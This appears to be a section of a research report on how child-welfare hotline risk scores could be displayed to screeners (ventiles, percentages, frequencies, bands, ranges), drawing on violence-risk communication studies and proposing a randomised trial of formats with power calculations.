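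Lists of the reasons for a score seem worth testing where screeners rate the case first and still search the records, because they can then compare the list with what they found. If the list replaces the search, it is more likely to make screeners trust the score than to help them notice its mistakes. This judgement is based on small design studies and experiments on other tasks. No published trial appears to have compared how often hotline screeners catch wrong scores with and without a list of reasons.

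## Would percentages, frequencies or ranges serve better, and how could a county find out?

A county could keep its model and procedure and change only how the screen displays the forecast. In Douglas County a score of 20 meant a 35 per cent chance of placement, so the screen could instead have shown "35 per cent", "35 out of 100 children" or "very high". Experiments with professionals who assess dangerousness, though not with hotline screeners, suggest that such a change can alter decisions.

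### Twenty per cent, or 20 patients out of 100

The main experiments concern psychiatric patients who might become violent. In *Violence Risk Assessment and Risk Communication* (Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor, 2000), forensic psychologists and psychiatrists read case summaries and judged how likely each patient was to harm somebody within six months of leaving hospital. The researchers mailed questionnaires to all 1,487 members of a professional academy, and 409 replied.

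*Risk as Analysis and Risk as Feelings* (Slovic, Finucane and colleagues, 2003) describes how clinicians responded to another expert's estimate of the risk that a patient, "Mr Jones", would be violent. Of those who read that 20 out of every 100 patients similar to him would commit an act of violence, 41 per cent would have refused to discharge him, compared with 21 per cent of those who read that similar patients had a 20 per cent chance of doing so.

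In follow-up studies, people who saw the percentage thought of one person who was unlikely to hurt anyone, while people who saw the frequency thought of violent patients. The researchers call this "imaging the numerator", meaning that people picture the 20 patients out of 100 who become violent and neglect the 80 who don't. A screener who reads that 35 out of 100 children went into care might similarly picture the 35.

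The experiment found that the frequency made clinicians more cautious, which at a hotline would probably mean more investigations, including unnecessary ones. It can't show which wording led to better decisions, because Mr Jones was hypothetical and there was no outcome to check.

The effect was different when clinicians made the estimate themselves. They gave lower figures on a frequency scale than on a probability scale, but for the same figure, those who used the frequency scale rated the patient as more dangerous. They also gave lower estimates on scales that offered finer distinctions among small probabilities, and instruction in making such judgements did not remove this effect. *Probability, Danger, and Coercion*, an earlier study by Slovic and Monahan, also found that estimates depended strongly on the response scale, among both forensic clinicians and other participants. A county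 that asks screeners to rate risk before they see the score should therefore expect the rating scale to affect their answers.

### Does the frequency effect hold up?

*Communicating violence risk* (Monahan, Heilbrun and colleagues, 2002), a follow-up survey of 226 experienced clinical psychologists with an interest in forensic work, only partly reproduced the effect. Frequencies again led to more cautious decisions, as did vivid descriptions of the violence, but only among psychologists who worked in forensic facilities. This could be a real difference between workplaces or a chance result in one subgroup. Like the forensic staff, screeners make decisions about danger every day, but that similarity is weak evidence of how they would respond.

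*A systematic review of risk communication in clinical trials* describes an experiment outside these professions, in which 240 people read about the side effects of an arthritis drug as frequencies, percentages or words. The format made no difference to their willingness to join a trial of the drug (p = 0.886). This result counts against a general rule that frequencies alarm people, but it doesn't contradict the finding about clinicians, because these readers were considering a risk to themselves.

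Independent evidence is also scarce. A University of Alabama thesis on judges in civil commitment cases, also titled *Communicating violence risk*, listed four earlier empirical studies of how decision-makers interpret violence risk messages or how the messages affect decisions. Slovic and Monahan both worked on three of the four.

### Words and plain percentages

Many users of risk tools prefer categories such as "high risk", but according to *Consistency and Construct Validity of the Five-Level System for Risk Communication*, professionals can interpret the same label very differently. Statistical measures such as percentile ranks also confuse some readers, so using numbers instead does not guarantee a shared understanding.

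*Clinician perspectives on the utility and acceptability of OxSATS*, a study of a suicide risk tool, found that 11 of the clinicians interviewed (73 per cent) preferred percentages to categories. But they wanted guidance on what level should concern them, and over half thought the tool underestimated the risk in the more serious of two practice cases. Screeners in a county that switched to percentages might also think their tool underestimates risk, because placement, like suicide, is uncommon, and even the highest-scoring children have a forecast well below 50 per cent.

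A percentage also needs a stated group and period. *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes*, a guide for designers of patient decision aids, criticises statements such as "The chance of developing diabetes is 10%" because they leave out whom the figure describes. Its preferred wording is "Every year 10% of those with pre-diabetes will develop diabetes", or the same statement as 10 in 100 people.

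Because the evidence is uneven, a county could combine formats. Palo Alto University's *Fairness, objectivity, and probability*, a summary of a 2019 study of jurors, advises expert witnesses to present risk in several formats so that jurors do not overestimate it. *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19* uses percentages as its main format but translates one of them into a frequency, to balance the impression each format gives. Hotline screeners may not read an extra format, just as they seem not to have read the percentages on Douglas County's screen.

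### Would fewer categories help?

Douglas County's placement rates differ only moderately in the middle of the scale, so a team would gain little by arguing over whether a family was an 11 or a 13. A display with fewer categories would prevent such arguments and hide many small errors. If a county grouped the 20 scores into four equal bands, 16 of the 19 steps from one score to the next would leave the display unchanged.

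The other three steps would change the display by a whole band. If each band stands for its middle score (3, 8, 13 or 18), those steps move the display 5 points each, or 15 in total. That averages 0.8 points over the 19 steps, compared with 1 on the full scale. Bands therefore remove little of the error and concentrate it on the few families near the edge of a band.

Bands also discard information where it matters most. In the county studied in *Better Together*, a single band for scores of 15 to 20 would give the same label to children whose placement rates differed more than threefold. *Improving risk assessment in forensic mental health*, which updates a tool for predicting violence by psychiatric patients, adds that bands can worsen calibration. When a tool is well calibrated, events forecast at 30 per cent happen about 30 per cent of the time. The Kentucky bail decisions suggest that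 people respond to the cutoffs between bands.

A better compromise might be to merge scores only where the risk hardly changes. Douglas County could show "under 5 per cent" for every score from 1 to 8 and a specific percentage for higher scores. A child who scores 9 would get a figure close to 5 per cent, so crossing the cutoff would make little visible difference.

No published trial appears to have tested deliberately coarsened scores on hotline staff. The Colorado trial's researchers suggest, from their results, that simpler tools may work better than elaborate ones designed to get round human biases. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (Nizri, Azaria and colleagues, 2025), an experiment with non-experts, lends some support to the elaborate approach. In it, calibrating a model's forecasts was not enough to bring people's decisions into line with them. Decisions followed the forecasts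 more closely when the researchers also adjusted the displayed figures using prospect theory, which holds that people give small probabilities too much weight. Participants did not report trusting the adjusted model more.

Under the weights that Tversky and Kahneman estimated in 1992, a typical person treats a 5 per cent chance of a loss as if it were about 11 per cent, and a 1.4 per cent chance as if it were 5. A county that corrected for this would show screeners 1.4 per cent when its own estimate was 5. That would be hard to defend to a family, and it would mislead any screener who read the figure accurately.

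### What would a range describe?

Suppose that Douglas County's 35 per cent came from 1,000 past children. The 95 per cent margin of error would be

1.96 × √(0.35 × 0.65 / 1,000) ≈ 0.03,

and the screen could show "32 to 38 per cent". This range describes how well the county knows the average rate for children with that score. More data would narrow it without making anybody surer about one boy, who will either go into care or not. A screener could easily take a narrow range as a sign that the tool knows this family well.

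Researchers have also studied prediction sets, which list every answer that the model cannot confidently rule out (*Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets*, 2024). The method suits tasks with many possible answers, such as naming the object in a photograph, but a placement prediction has only two. If a set had to contain the correct answer 95 per cent of the time, a low-scoring child would get "no placement", while a child with a 10 per cent risk and a child with a 35 per cent risk would both get "placement or no placement".

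The most useful uncertainty to show screeners is probably whether the tool found the right records. When Vaithianathan and colleagues described the Douglas tool in 2019, the county's systems linked a person to past records only if the name, social security number and date of birth all matched. Some of these details may be missing when the call comes in, which leaves the model with a partial history. The county did adopt extra matching rules that the developers recommended. With a line such as "records found for 2 of 4 people", a screener would know when to distrust a low score. For a doubtful match, the screen could show two scores, such as 12 without the uncertain records and 17 with them.

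### One child in seven formats

Suppose the teacher's report about the hungry boy had reached Douglas County and he had scored 20. The table shows how the screen could display that score, with the range taken from the invented sample of 1,000.

| Format | What the screen says | What a screener could wrongly conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Ventile | 20 out of 20 | Placement is almost certain |
| Bare percentage | 35% risk | There is a 35 per cent chance that his mother is neglecting him now |
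| Percentage with its group | 35% of children with similar records would go into care within two years if investigated | The figure takes account of what the teacher said |
| Frequency | 35 out of 100 such children would go into care | He is in more danger than a child with a 35 per cent risk |
| Reversed frequency | 65 out of 100 such children would stay out of care | Closing the report is safe |
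| Range | 32 to 38% | The tool knows this boy's risk to within 3 points |
| Word | Very high | He will probably go into care, or is in immediate danger |

Showing a ventile or a percentage could push decisions in opposite directions. A score of 20 is the top of its scale, but 35 per cent means placement is less likely than not. The undecided team that got no help from a score of 8 might have closed the report if the screen had shown only "under 5 per cent". Replacing ventiles with percentages would probably reduce investigations, especially in the middle of the scale, unless the screen also gave the average rate for comparison. This prediction comes from the arithmetic, as nobody has tried the change.

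Adding another true figure could create a new misunderstanding. When the developers scored past reports, they found that 27 per cent of the children who scored 20 and were screened out were reported again and went into care within two years. If the screen showed this next to the 35 per cent for children who were screened in, a screener might infer that investigating a family raises the chance of placement by 8 percentage points. But the two groups differ in other ways, because staff chose which reports to investigate.

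Percentages also go out of date more easily than ranks. The Douglas model was trained on reports made in 2015 and 2016, more than two years before its launch. If courts later placed half as many children in care, the true percentage for a score of 20 would fall to about 17 per cent, but those children might still be the riskiest 5 per cent. A county that displays percentages has to keep checking them against recent outcomes.

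### A trial of formats

A trial could settle much of this. The same model would score every report, and a computer would randomly choose the format shown to the screener and the supervisor. Four formats would be enough to start with: the ventile, a percentage with the group it refers to, the matching frequency, and a tier. The screen would have to show only the chosen format, and any default or approval rule would have to apply equally under all four. Allegheny would need to keep its supervisor approval rule but suspend the labels that now hide the number on many reports.

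The trial should include only discretionary reports. A family reported again should keep the same format, as families in the Colorado trial stayed in the same group.

The first measure would be the screen-in rate. To distinguish a rate of 50 per cent from one of 55 per cent with 80 per cent power, at the usual 5 per cent significance level, the number of reports needed under each format is

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.55 × 0.45) / 0.05² ≈ 1,560.

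Allegheny handled 10,946 discretionary reports in the seventeen months that De-Arteaga and colleagues studied, or about 640 a month, so it could compare two formats in about five months. Smaller counties would take much longer. The Colorado trial randomised 2,832 reports in seventeen months, which would be just enough to compare two formats, because the requirement falls to about 1,370 reports per format at that county's 30 per cent screen-in rate.

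The trial needs to compare how steeply the screen-in rate rises with the score, rather than rely on the overall rate. Staff can investigate only so many families, so a format could shift investigations between low-scoring and high-scoring children without changing the total. Suppose that staff shown ventiles investigate 40 per cent of reports in the lower half of the scale and 60 per cent in the upper half, while staff shown percentages investigate 42.5 and 57.5 per cent. The overall rate is 50 per cent in both cases, but the gap between the halves narrows from 20 points to 15. Detecting that change takes about four times as many reports as detecting a 5-point change in the overall rate.

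| Comparison | Reports per format | Total | Time at Allegheny's 2016–17 pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall rate, 50 against 55 per cent, two formats | 1,560 | 3,120 | 5 months |
| The same, with three formats each compared to the ventile | 2,080 | 8,320 | 13 months |
| Gap between high and low scores, 20 against 15 points, two formats | 6,100 | 12,200 | 19 months |
| Rate among reports scoring 18 or more, 50 against 55 per cent, two formats | 6,500 | 13,000 | 20 months |

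The second row uses a stricter significance level because making three comparisons increases the probability of a false positive. The last row assumes that 24 per cent of reports score 18 or more, as they did under the second version of the Allegheny tool. Allegheny's 10,946 reports would be plenty for the first comparison but slightly too few for either of the last two. A larger county could make all the comparisons. Haim and Vaithianathan had about 130,000 observations from 2020 to 2023, each for one person on one report.

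These figures assume that the computer assigns formats to reports. If it assigned them to screeners instead, the trial would fail in any one county. Reports handled by the same screener resemble each other, which multiplies the required sample by

1 + (m − 1) × ρ,

where m is the number of reports per screener and ρ measures how much screeners differ. If screeners' own rates typically varied by 7 points around the average, ρ would be about 0.02. With 20 screeners sharing 10,946 reports, m is about 547 and the multiplier is nearly 12. The trial would need about 34 screeners for each format, and Allegheny had 21 in total in 2016.

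When every screener uses every format, differences between screeners mostly cancel out, although the trial still has to allow for some screeners responding to a format more than others. However, screeners may learn to translate between formats. If they notice that families with long histories get a score of 20 in one format and 35 per cent in another, they may start to read one as the other, and the trial would then understate how much the formats differ in their effects. Having each screener use one format for several weeks at a time, with the formats in random order, would reduce this problem but not remove it.

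Later harm to children should be the second measure, but the trial could not include enough children to show which format reduces harm more. The Colorado trial, with 4,681 children, only just detected a reduction in harm of 0.05 standard deviations. A trial would need about 9,200 children to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect that size. The difference between two formats is probably smaller than the difference between a score and no score, and if it were half as large, the trial would need about 37,000. Hospital records would still be worth collecting as a safety check. The county should follow every child for the same length of time, because children who entered the Colorado trial late had little time to appear in the hospital data.

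The third measure is how often screeners catch wrong scores. The live trial would produce few errors to study, because a county can't plant them in real reports and should correct any fault as soon as it finds one. It could use practice cases instead. If 30 screeners each judged 20 invented reports with a wrong score attached, spread evenly over the four formats, there would be 150 judgements per format. That is enough to distinguish a format in which screeners catch half of the errors from one in which they catch two thirds, although this doesn't allow for the same people making repeated judgements. The exercise would take a few days of staff time. A county could run it before the live trial and drop any format that made screeners clearly worse at noticing errors.
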